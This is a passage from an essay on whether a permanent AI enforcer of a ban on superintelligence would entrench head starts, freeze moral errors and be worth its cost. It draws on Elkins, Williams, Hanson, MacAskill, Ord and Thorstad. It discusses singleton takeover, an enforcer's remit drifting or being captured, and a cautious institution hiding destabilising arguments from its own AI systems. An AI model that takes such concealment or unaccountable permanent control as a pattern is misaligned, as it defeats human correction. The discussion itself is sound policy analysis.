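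Human constitutions have usually escaped permanent capture because they did not last. In their 2009 book *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789. They estimated a life expectancy of 19 years and found that only half last more than nine. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had argued in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (2017) measures lifespan differently, from a constitution's first appearance to its last influence on others, and also finds that nearly all are short-lived.

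Wars, coups and regime changes account for part of this, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that a constitution's design also matters. Constitutions tend to last longer when more groups have a stake in them, when they are easier to amend, and when they are more detailed. The US Constitution has lasted despite being short and very hard to amend, and judges have supplied much of the flexibility that its amendment procedure lacks.

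The 19-year figure is almost no guide to how long an AI enforcer would survive, since founders would build it to withstand coups and invasions. The findings on design are more useful. An enforcer with many founding parties would have more people watching for capture. The finding about detail suggests that a narrow rule may need a long text. A one-sentence ban leaves its enforcer to work out the limits, whereas a longer text can spell out where the enforcer may search and what it may do with what it finds.

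Short-lived constitutions also had a benefit that a permanent enforcer would remove. When rulers captured a constitution, or judges stretched it too far, the next one could start again. This was often violent and destroyed good provisions together with bad ones, but without such restarts, every extension of an enforcer's power could be permanent. If the remit had a 1% chance of widening in each century and could never narrow again, the chance that it still had its original width after ten thousand years would be about 37%. After a hundred thousand years it would be about 0.004%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a narrow enforcer needs a way to shrink as well as protection against growth. The economist Robin Hanson warns against strong central powers partly because he fears that nobody could undo their mistakes.

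### A frozen head start

Even if an enforcer did exactly what its founders wrote for a million years, and no official ever misused it, it could still settle far more than its rule mentions. If the rule stops weaker groups from catching up with stronger ones, whoever was ahead on the first day stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. Better error correction makes this worse because it makes the rule last longer.

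The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest human example. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

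The treaty was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. The countries without nuclear weapons could threaten to refuse, which gave them some leverage until May 1995, when the members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. An amendment can't take away the five's status either, because each of them can veto it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but in 2026 all five still have nuclear weapons.

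The ban probably did a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The division into two classes didn't decide everything else, because countries could still compete in other ways. West Germany and Japan became richer than Britain without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had tens of thousands. The treaty also preserved the nuclear advantage imperfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons anyway, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

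A ban on superintelligence might leave countries less room to compete than a ban on nuclear weapons, because AI could affect every kind of power at once. A country without nuclear weapons can still have excellent factories and universities. If AI systems did most of the work there, a country confined to weaker AI would fall behind in both. The MIRI draft treaty could have a similar effect, because its limit of 10^24 FLOP applies only to new training runs. Suppose one company already owned a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model kept falling threefold a year, a newcomer could match it within the limit in a little over four years. But the draft's research ban is meant to stop that fall, so the gap could last as long as the treaty.

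This part of the comparison applies almost unchanged to AI, because a frozen head start doesn't depend on how the enforcer works. The effect would be stronger, though. Four countries got round the nuclear ban by staying outside the treaty or leaving it, but nobody could leave the territory of an enforcer that had reached every star system first.

The initial distribution might matter even more in space. Forethought's essay suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. "Finders keepers" would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill adds that a principled method of allocation could also turn out badly if its principles were mistaken. Even if attack were easy, an enforcer that banned weapons of conquest would similarly entrench the first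 owners, because nobody could take their systems by force. If the enforcer also licensed departures, its licensing rules would determine who the first owners were.

Even a simple guarantee of equality can freeze an advantage. Article V of the United States Constitution provides that no state may lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. At the 1790 census, the largest state had about twelve times as many people as the smallest. By 2020, California had 68 times as many as Wyoming, and each still had two senators. The founders meant to protect small states, but probably none of them had such a large ratio in mind.

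An enforcer could correct such advantages by redistributing computing power or star systems every few centuries. But it would then need to decide what a fair share was, measure what everyone had, and take property from those with too much. That would be a much broader job than enforcing a ban on superintelligence. So founders must either accept that the rule will favour somebody or give the enforcer a large part in running the economy.

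The founders can reduce the problem by settling how AI access and star systems will be distributed before the enforcer starts. The founding agreement could give every party equal access to the permitted AI systems, as LawAI's proposal for equal access to chips would do on a smaller scale, and it could leave most star systems unallocated until more people have had a say. Parties that are behind should insist on this before they sign, because they would have nothing left to withhold under a permanent enforcer. Countries without nuclear weapons could at least have refused to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

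## Whether a permanent enforcer would end moral progress

A rule that preserves a head start in wealth or computing power could also preserve a moral mistake. In 1700 almost every powerful state allowed slavery somewhere in its territory, and few of their rulers saw much wrong with it. If today's founders share an equally serious moral error, an enforcer that lasts a million years might preserve it for just as long, even if they mean well.

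The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Our moral beliefs probably contain serious errors that we have not found.
2. People corrected past errors through argument, social experiments, emigration, rivalry between societies, generational change and revolt.
3. A permanent enforcer closes these routes.
4. Nothing else would do their work.
5. So a permanent enforcer ends moral progress, and the errors in place on its first day last as long as it does.

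A permanent enforcer would end moral progress only if it prevented us from correcting our moral mistakes. Locking in a broad set of values would probably do that, but enforcing a few narrow restraints might leave us free to correct most of those mistakes.

### Errors nobody has noticed

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it, by which he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. Nearly every earlier society had a horrific blind spot, even though many of its members thought well of themselves. The Romans, for example, were proud of abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right, especially since his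 own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Williams also argues from arithmetic. Suppose we are 95% confident on each of fifteen independent questions, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, that our practice is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that we are right about all fifteen is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Williams considers even this figure optimistic, because a full list would be longer and many of the possible errors exclude one another. We might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both, and fifteen mutually exclusive errors with a 5% chance each would add up to a 75% chance of error. But a single bias might affect several beliefs at once, which would lower the chance of at least one error.

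Williams assumes that there are moral facts we can be wrong about. People who deny this can still worry that later generations, knowing more, will reject some of our values but have to live under them anyway.

The same arithmetic gives founders a reason to prefer a narrow rule. Suppose each rule that an enforcer upholds has an independent 5% chance of being a catastrophic moral error. A code of a hundred rules would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one such error. A ban on superintelligence needs three supporting bans, on destructive weapons, rival powers and unlicensed departures. Those four rules would have about a 19% chance, which is far lower but still a high chance of making a moral catastrophe permanent.

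### How people corrected past errors

The abolition of slavery is a standard example of moral progress, but people disagree about what drives such changes. MacAskill gives most of the credit to reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion. Schliesser (2023) points out in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that MacAskill's key example is the Quaker campaign against slavery inspired by Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century radical whose writing appealed partly to conscience. But Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on Overcoming Bias, doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and so doubts that it will in future.

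The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call inclusive morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group, a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. They compare hostility to outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow when they detect predators. People develop this hostility when they meet signs of danger such as attack, disease or competition for resources, and *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016) adds that they pick up these signs while growing up. On this account, a society may need to be safe for a generation before its morals improve, and it can lose its gains if the danger returns.

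Buchanan and Powell also think that this kind of progress requires people to state, criticise and revise the norms they have been following. In their review of the book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) find this account too intellectual. They argue that British abolitionism only looks like a sudden success, because the norms and institutions that made it possible had developed through cultural evolution over thousands of generations. On their view, reasoning produces new ideas, and cultural competition determines which ones spread.

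Evidence about the other routes is mixed. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill's Forethought essay extends this idea to morality. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that the death of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years without ageing. Caplan gives rivalry some credit too, because Soviet party members lost faith when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

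How much a narrow enforcer would hinder moral progress depends on what drives that progress. If it comes mostly from argument, a ban on superintelligence would leave its main source in place, because people could still debate almost anything. If Hanson is right, free debate protects progress less, and it matters much more whether societies can still compete and diverge from one another.

On Buchanan and Powell's account, an enforcer could also help moral progress by preventing wars of extermination and other catastrophes, because people become more inclusive when they are secure. But perceived danger makes people less inclusive, just as real danger does. An enforcer that kept reminding people of hidden builders who might kill everyone could make them more suspicious of outsiders, even if it had already made the world safe.

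### Which routes an enforcer would close

Bostrom lists some ways the rest of the world limits the damage when one state goes wrong. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and its people may leave. Technology and science may filter in from outside, and flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would work against a bad singleton, because no society would be outside its control.

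His list is a strong argument against broad value lock-in. Under a narrow enforcer, though, many societies would still exist in its territory, and each could overtake the others, imitate them or take in their refugees. Only the enforcer would have no rivals. The table compares the six routes under an enforcer that bans unsanctioned superintelligence and one that upholds all its founders' values.

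| Route | Narrow enforcer | Broad enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Open, apart from some technical research | People may talk, but cannot act on conclusions that conflict with the founders' values |
| Social experiment | Open, except for communities that include superintelligent minds | Open only within the founders' values |
| Emigration | Open between societies, but the ban applies at every destination | Every destination has the same values |
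| Rivalry between societies | Mostly open, but closed in the most capable AI and the most destructive weapons | Rivals can differ only where the founders had no preference |
| Generational change | Open among the population; the enforcer doesn't change | People may change their minds, but the enforced values stay the same |
| Revolt | Open against local governments, closed against the enforcer | Closed |

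A narrow enforcer therefore leaves argument and generational change almost untouched, and closes only part of the other routes. The important exception is the ban itself. People could argue against it for centuries, move to another star and raise children who hated it, but the ban would remain unless the founders had provided a way to lift it. Williams separates recognising a moral error from acting on that recognition, and a narrow enforcer may leave people able to recognise that the ban is wrong but unable to act on it.

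An AI enforcer would also remove a milder form of resistance than revolt, the refusal to cooperate. In the 1850s some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, and several states obstructed the federal law that required the escapees' return. Slavery depended on many people who could refuse in this way, but loyal machines could enforce a ban without human cooperation, so guards or jurors who objected could never weaken it.

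Some of these routes may close even if nobody builds an enforcer. Immortal rulers and parents who choose their children's preferences would both weaken generational change. MacAskill also imagines people altering their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion, or making themselves permanently abhor some opinion because their community expects it. A narrow enforcer would neither cause nor prevent any of this, so it should not be blamed for everything that might slow moral change after it is installed.

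### An enforcer installed in 1700

Suppose the rulers of 1700 had acquired an invincible enforcer and given it one rule, that nobody may take property from its owner except as the law of 1700 allows. That law counted some human beings as property, so the enforcer would have blocked any later law that freed them against their owners' will.

Lay could still have preached, and Quakers could still have freed their own slaves. But the enforcer would have put down the revolt that enslaved people began in Haiti in 1791, and runaways would have had nowhere to go. When Parliament ended slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million but gave them no choice, so the enforcer would have blocked that too. Abolition would have needed every owner's consent. Even with only a thousand owners, each independently 99% likely to agree, the chance that all would agree is about 0.004%.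 Slavery would still have existed in 1900 even if nearly everyone abhorred it by then.

Suppose the rulers had banned a single weapon instead. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets. An enforcer could have made that agreement universal and permanent, and hardly anyone today would want the ban lifted. As long as the enforcer stayed out of everything else, the Haitian and French revolutions could still have been fought with ordinary bullets, and the campaigns for abolition and women's votes could still have gone ahead.

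Much depends on which weapon is banned, however. If the rulers had banned muskets, power would have stayed with whoever could afford cavalry and fortresses, and the Haitian rebels would have had far less chance. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, Japan almost completely gave up guns for a time while it was isolated, but the government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Under a permanent ban, no such fleet could have come. That would not obviously have been a moral loss, because pressure from rivals can destroy a good restraint as easily as a bad one. The routes in the table therefore don't always lead to progress.

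The rulers could also have banned a technology unless they gave permission. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698. Suppose the enforcer forbids steam engines unless the monarchs of 1700 approve, and keeps copies of their minds to consult. One monarch, Louis XIV, issued a code regulating slavery in the French colonies in 1685 and ended the legal toleration of French Protestants the same year. His copy could offer steam power to any country that kept slavery and banned Protestant worship. A country that refused would do without railways and factories while its neighbours industrialised. The ban doesn't mention slavery or religion, but the monarchs could use it to control both for as long as people wanted steam engines. If every monarch had to approve, the most stubborn one could set the conditions.

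Without permission, the ban might also have slowed moral progress by keeping people poor. Williams points out that societies struggling to survive lack the resources for major reforms, and Buchanan and Powell expect insecurity to make people less inclusive. A ban on superintelligence would probably do less of this harm, because the AI it allowed might still make people very rich.

Of these three enforcers, the one with the monarchs' veto most resembles a ban on unsanctioned superintelligence. Superintelligence would probably be worth more than steam power, so whoever could permit it could ask for more in return.

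### Replacing what the enforcer closes

Founders could try to build new sources of correction into the system. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that because we can't predict which institutions will be best in the distant future, it may be wiser to make institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning. Bostrom thinks a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies in its territory. An enforcer could, for instance, guarantee everyone the right to move between settlements, which would protect emigration better than most governments have.

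Each of these duties would broaden the rule. To promote useful experiments, the enforcer would have to judge which ones were worth protecting and decide what to do about communities that don't want to experiment. Schliesser makes a similar criticism of MacAskill, arguing that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and cautious views as well as exploratory ones. He also objects that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, presume to make laws for humanity without its consent. Founders with a mandate to promote moral progress for a million years would be even more open to that objection.

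A narrow enforcer needs much less of this, because the power to reconsider the ban is the only one it takes away completely from later generations. A broad enforcer would need replacements for all six routes. It would also have to accept their results when they contradicted the founders' values, and then it would no longer be enforcing those values.

Williams's criticism of Prohibition suggests one way to preserve the power to reconsider. The Eighteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution banned alcohol directly instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. Later legislators, who had seen its effects, therefore needed a supermajority to end the ban. Founders could similarly give the enforcer a permanent ability to stop superintelligence projects and let each generation decide whether to use it. However, a single careless generation could then allow something irreversible.

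### When the ban is the mistake

A narrow rule holds back moral progress least when the rule is right. In the worst case, the rule is wrong and remains the only error after later generations have corrected all the others, because the enforcer protects it.

The United States nearly adopted such a rule. In 1861, while Southern states were seceding, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment from granting it. The amendment was one sentence long and never mentioned slavery by name. Its supporters understandably wanted to prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and should have preferred a disastrous war to a mistake that nobody could undo.

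His judgement doesn't apply directly to superintelligence. The Civil War killed more than 600,000 people but left a country that could go on correcting its errors, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct anything. The example still shows that a short rule adopted to avoid a catastrophe can be the greatest moral error of its time.

Superintelligent minds might matter morally, perhaps more than we do, and the ban might prevent an enormous number of excellent lives. How bad this would be depends on a dispute in population ethics. Schmidt and Barrett note that some philosophers deny that a future with more happy lives is better. On that view, a superintelligence that nobody creates has lost nothing. But the ban could also harm minds that already exist, such as a person whose implants have made her more intelligent than the ban allows, or an AI system that wants to improve itself. If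 somebody built a superintelligence illegally, the enforcer might have to kill it.

Later generations might then see the ban as we see old prohibitions on harmless sexual behaviour. Buchanan and Powell count the removal of unnecessary moral constraints as a form of progress. An enforcer can hold back this kind of progress even if it forbids only one thing.

The AI systems that enforce the ban might also matter morally. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that resetting minds to earlier versions and testing them in staged crises would raise severe ethical problems if done to humans, though it might be possible to design AI systems that such treatment doesn't harm. Suppose an enforcer ran a million systems and reset each of them daily, and each reset was one hundredth as bad as killing a person. The yearly harm would equal 3.65 million killings. Williams treats about a million victims a year as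 the scale of a moral catastrophe. On these invented figures, an enforcer's own methods could be a worse wrong than anything in its rule.

Founders risk catastrophe whether they permit superintelligence or ban it, because permitting it might kill everyone and banning it might wrong the minds that would otherwise have existed. Williams makes the same point about war, where a country can go wrong by fighting too often or by failing to rescue people from tyrants.

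People might also need superintelligence to find moral truths that depend on facts nobody yet knows how to establish. For example, Williams raises the possibility that each human brain contains a second consciousness that takes orders from the dominant one. If so, there may be 300 million people in America whose suffering nobody has tried to relieve.

There are two good replies to this. First, past progress didn't need superhuman intelligence. Anybody could follow the case against slavery, and the main obstacles were probably self-interest and prejudice. A ban on superintelligence would still allow large numbers of human-level AI systems to think about ethics for centuries, so it would only rule out discovering truths that no amount of human-level thought could reach. Second, people couldn't safely act on a superintelligence's moral advice until they had good reason to trust it, and most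 supporters of the ban would lift it on roughly that condition.

These replies are much weaker against a ban that nobody can lift. Even a ban that people can lift has a problem if only a superintelligence could produce convincing evidence against it. Voters would see no reason to permit a superintelligence, and the ban would continue because it had prevented anyone from learning that it was wrong.

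### Would the enforcer have to stop philosophy?

An enforcer could also end moral progress by suppressing ideas that might change its mind. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a very cautious institution might do this. If an argument repeatedly led its AI systems to doubt their goals, the institution could build simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it from the others. When it had to make a decision without the argument, it could choose an imperfect option that was clearly not disastrous. It could also avoid unnecessary philosophy and, if powerful enough, stop everyone else from doing any. Even incoherent values could then remain stable, because nobody would discover the incoherence.

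Williams rejects extreme moral caution, in which a society tries to avoid doing wrong by affecting the world as little as possible. He argues that such a society would neglect its duties to help others and would learn nothing, leaving its children as ignorant as their parents. A society without philosophy would likewise learn nothing about moral questions.

A narrow enforcer would have less reason to monitor or restrict moral philosophy. An institution that upholds justice or a religion relies on concepts that philosophers constantly dispute, so almost any new moral argument could unsettle it. An inspector that measures the size of training runs relies on far fewer such concepts, so it can let people write as much moral philosophy as they like without needing to read it.

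But the enforcer can't avoid moral argument completely. The meanings of "superintelligence" and "permission" are also open to dispute, especially once there are merged minds and enhanced humans. And whenever the enforcer stopped a project, the builders could argue that the ban was wrong and that enforcing it would kill a being more valuable than any human. This is the argument most likely to cause drift in a faithful enforcer, and it would also be the most important one to hear if the ban were a mistake.

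The enforcer could refuse to consider arguments against the ban without silencing anyone else. It would pass them to whoever had the authority to lift the ban and act only on their decision. This arrangement would fail if the enforcer came to treat public debate as a source of contamination, because the AI systems that counted the votes would have to operate among people who had heard the arguments. Founders would therefore need to forbid the enforcer from restricting moral debate, even when it had reason to fear the result.

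### If reflection leads to the same place

The objection would be much weaker if every institution that thought carefully enough about ethics reached similar conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests this could happen if there are moral facts that any careful thinker would eventually discover, or if there are good arguments for cooperating with civilisations too distant ever to meet. Those arguments would rest on the idea that agents who reason alike tend to make the same choices.

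In that case the enforcer's own reflection would replace the routes it had closed. Even the enforcer that protected the property law of 1700 would eventually conclude that it should free the slaves, as long as its founders had allowed it to reflect. The premise that nothing replaces the lost routes would then be false, even for broad lock-in. But the enforcer would no longer guard any rule reliably, since it would drop a ban on superintelligence if it found good moral reasons to. Founders who wanted a guarantee would have to prevent it from reflecting, and the objection would apply in full to them.

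Convergence might also come too slowly. If an enforcer took five hundred years to give up slavery, about twenty generations would live and die as slaves before it did. Agreement does not guarantee truth either, since advanced cultures could come to share the same values for bad reasons. Hanson describes how competition makes the fittest values the most common, and these need not be the best. He guesses that values would converge much faster if central organisations regulated competition, which is a reason to give the enforcer as little control over competition as possible.

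A narrow enforcer might be the least likely kind to benefit from moral discovery. If its only goal is to keep training runs below a limit, it could understand every moral truth and still have no reason to act on any of them. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind can recognise a moral truth without being motivated by it, but founders who wanted a dependable inspector would try to build one that could. It would not need to censor philosophy, because philosophy couldn't change what it did. But it would also never notice on its own that the ban was wrong, or care if it did. If reflection does lead people to agree, the agreement that matters is among those the enforcer governs, and they could lift the ban only through whatever procedure the founders had left them.

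## Whether stability is worth the cost

Even a ban that held back some moral progress could be worth having if the world without it would probably end in extinction or a tyranny imposed by someone else. People who hold this view mostly argue that risks recur until something stops them, that a little lock-in can prevent much more, that some permanent state is inevitable, and that safety would give people time to work out what they want. Each of these arguments could establish the need for stability without justifying an enforcer that nobody can remove.

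### Risks that recur

Ord calls the goal existential security, a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. If humanity faces a 1% risk every century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the risk is 0.001% a century, the chance is about 99%. One careful generation can't improve these odds much, because later generations have to be just as careful. Founders who care about the distant future therefore want something that will keep the risk low after they die.

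The philosopher David Thorstad works through this reasoning in *High risk, low reward*, with results that would surprise many people who worry about extinction. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a 20% risk and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds only f × v. Even eliminating this century's risk adds no more than the value of one century, because the risk returns in the next one.

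An enforcer would cut the risk in every century. Thorstad values such a cut at f/(1 − f) × v/r, where f is the fraction of risk removed, v is the value of a century, and r is the starting risk per century. If r is 20%, a 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries, and a 99.9% cut is worth almost 5,000, so an enforcer's supporters have good reason to care about rare lapses. Thorstad grants that removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but he knows of no proposal that could do it, and he doubts that institutions founded today will have descendants in millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that they could, if somebody solves the alignment problem.

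A ban on superintelligence would not bring existential security by itself. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six and the risk from AI at about one in ten. Removing all the AI risk would leave roughly 7%, and at that risk per century humanity could expect to last about thirteen more centuries. The enforcer's secondary ban on weapons of worldwide destruction would have to deal with most of the remaining risk, including engineered pandemics. So founders who wanted existential security would be relying on a rule they had added only to protect the enforcer.

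Ord's figures are for this century, and the risk might fall without enforcement. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they can already destroy themselves but have not yet learned to limit what they do. If humanity is in such a period, it needs to survive only a few dangerous centuries. In Thorstad's model, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the period lasts. With a 20% risk in each of two perilous centuries and a 0.01% risk in every century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares the short period to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should put a lot of effort into surviving it. A person with the same daily risk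 for a whole year will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall soon:

- **Wisdom.** Humanity might become more united and take the danger more seriously. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people already, so a government of everybody would have less than seven times as many to protect as either of them does. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a much larger factor than that.
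- **Wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that rich societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that most of the feared risk comes from new technology and not from consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.
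- **Space settlement.** Living on several planets protects people from asteroids and volcanoes, but on Ord's estimates such natural risks are a tiny part of the total. Somebody who released an engineered plague on Earth could probably get it to Mars as well.

He leaves out one reason, that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, saying that this depends on questions about AI too large for his paper. His doubts therefore count against people who expect to reach safety without an enforcer, but they do not weaken the case for one. An online encyclopedia entry on the *time of perils*, citing a comment by Carl Shulman, lists as one reason for optimism that the same AI police systems could enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years. People who expect risk to fall for that reason are already assuming there will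 be an enforcer.

### A little lock-in to prevent a lot

MacAskill's second argument, which he calls the lock-in paradox, is that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values", as Hanson quotes him on Overcoming Bias. MacAskill reasons that if nobody interferes, cultural evolution will decide the future, and the winners will be whichever ideologies produce the most military power and try hardest to eliminate their competitors. He suggests free speech, political experiments, and international rules that stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

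He also argues, in a passage that Schliesser quotes, that if everyone could be sure nobody would lock in the world's values, nobody would need to do it first. Competitors would then have less reason to skimp on precautions against an AI takeover, or to use military force to stay ahead. This is the best argument for setting up an enforcer early, since the benefits would begin at once, not only in a million years.

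But a ban on superintelligence only partly serves this purpose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a permanent regime needs only human-level AI, so the founders of a local tyranny could obey the ban and still rule forever. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The enforcer would stop such a regime from conquering its neighbours. But if it also banned weapons of conquest everywhere, it would protect the regime from invasion, which is how Hitler's regime ended.

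Founders who take the paradox seriously would need another rule against permanent local tyranny, and the enforcer would have to judge which governments were tyrannies. A right to leave would be easier to police, because an inspector could check whether people were able to board a ship and would not have to judge their government. But it would do little for people whose rulers had designed them to be content. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would probably work this way, and would not need surveillance because its citizens would never want to rebel.

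Hanson objects that MacAskill's plan to keep values from becoming permanent is the most likely thing to make them permanent. He says MacAskill conflates two ways in which values might stop changing. One immortal power could take over and prevent deviation, or competition among many societies could slowly settle on the fittest values. MacAskill wants central powers strong enough to limit competition and prevent the second outcome, but Hanson thinks such powers could cause the first. He says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk from the regulations he favours. Hanson also suspects that many people who want to regulate competition believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose, although he says MacAskill is less confident than that.

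Hanson also doubts that any power can easily keep its values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change, and software never ages but still decays as people modify it. If he is right, an enforcer might drift from its ban within a few centuries, and a tyranny would drift too. This doubt is consistent with his main objection, because a central authority that had removed all competition would face little outside pressure to change, and so could keep values from changing even if its machines were unreliable.

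Part of the criticism doesn't apply to a narrow enforcer, because it wouldn't regulate which religions or economies succeed. But Hanson worries about what a central power is able to do, and an enforcer that can stop any army in its territory is more capable than anything MacAskill proposes. The paradox supports such an enforcer only if its remit stays narrow. If the remit widened, either gradually or because someone captured the enforcer, the founders would have produced the thorough lock-in they meant to prevent.

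### Whether some permanent state is coming anyway

Suppose the world has a 0.1% chance each year of entering some state it will never leave. The chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. *AGI and Lock-in* makes this argument without figures and calls it a solid reason to expect that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. Many permanent states seem possible today, such as a world dictatorship or a universal religion. If all of them ever became permanently very unlikely, something would have stabilised the world enough to rule them out. On this view, some things will eventually become fixed, and the only choice is which ones.

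*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might settle without anyone planning it once society had invented every major technology, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could cheaply align AI systems that worked equally well whatever their goal. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that civilisation will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into chiefdoms, cities, nations and international bodies.

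The conclusion depends on the yearly chance staying roughly constant. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance that the world would ever enter a permanent state would be only about 18%. Defenders of the argument can ask what would make the yearly chance fall so reliably. If institutions that keep working for thousands of years would be lowering it, the world has already locked something in. The chance could also fall because people lose interest in ruling one another, but hardly anything in history suggests that they will.

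The argument is much weaker as a reason to act soon. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of lock-in stays at 0.1%, and that the chance of the permanent state being good rises steadily from 20% now to 80% in 1,000 years, as people learn more, and then stays there. Founders who fixed the world's arrangements today would have a 20% chance of choosing well. If they waited, lock-in would still come, usually within a few thousand years, but the chance of a good outcome would be about 58%. If power became more concentrated with time, the chance of a good permanent state could fall instead, and waiting would be a mistake. A constant yearly chance of lock-in is consistent with either trend.

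Contact with alien civilisations could limit how long a "permanent" enforcer lasts. Hanson expects that a power dominating Earth's civilisation would have to compete with other expanding civilisations in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't treat its rule as permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect first contact to be billions of years away, but people could still live under a bad enforcer for ten million years before then. Contact would be a problem for a ban on superintelligence, because a civilisation that had gone without it for a billion years might meet others that had built it. The civilisation could keep its territory if defence is easier than attack, but if attack is easier it could be helpless, because its enforcer would have only human-level AI to fight with.

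### Time to think

Safety might also be valuable because it would give people time to deliberate. MacAskill proposes a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate what a good life and a good society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before taking irreversible steps such as locking in values or spreading across the stars. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes existential security followed by deliberation about the universe.

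The case for a long reflection favors an enforcer that ends, or at least one that obeys the reflection's outcome. If the people reflecting decided in 2700 that superintelligence was safe and desirable, continuing to forbid it would defeat the purpose for which they had accepted the enforcer. Protecting the reflection also requires more than a ban on superintelligence. MacAskill counts settling other stars among the irreversible steps, so the enforcer would have to prevent that too, for centuries. Letting settlers leave with a copy of the enforcer on board would allow one of those steps before people had finished deciding whether to take it.

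Who does the reflecting matters as much as how long it takes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a smaller group holding power could also reflect for a few hundred years and grow steadily surer of its own values. The group would experience this as careful reflection, but everyone outside it would see a slow value lock-in.

Schliesser's complaint that MacAskill legislates for humanity without its consent applies here too. He borrows the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's idea that people's basic interest is less in choosing their own ends than in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant. Some people might find it repugnant for humanity to spend centuries in a supervised debate about ethics, or might think the true religion settled the matter long ago. An AI enforcer has an advantage over a human police force here, since nobody would have to carry out orders against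 their conscience. Schliesser also expects indignation to lead to political resistance. An invincible enforcer could defeat that resistance, but the people resisting might still have a just complaint.

Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much, but says more of it probably wouldn't hurt. He objects to the powers needed to keep the long reflection stable. If he is right, the long reflection has the usual dangers of an enforcer and a smaller benefit than its supporters hope for.

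### Bargains that have to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting to lock in agreements means losing some bargains that benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Insurance, for example, has to be bought before lightning strikes the house. Most others who write about lock-in advise waiting, because later generations will know more.

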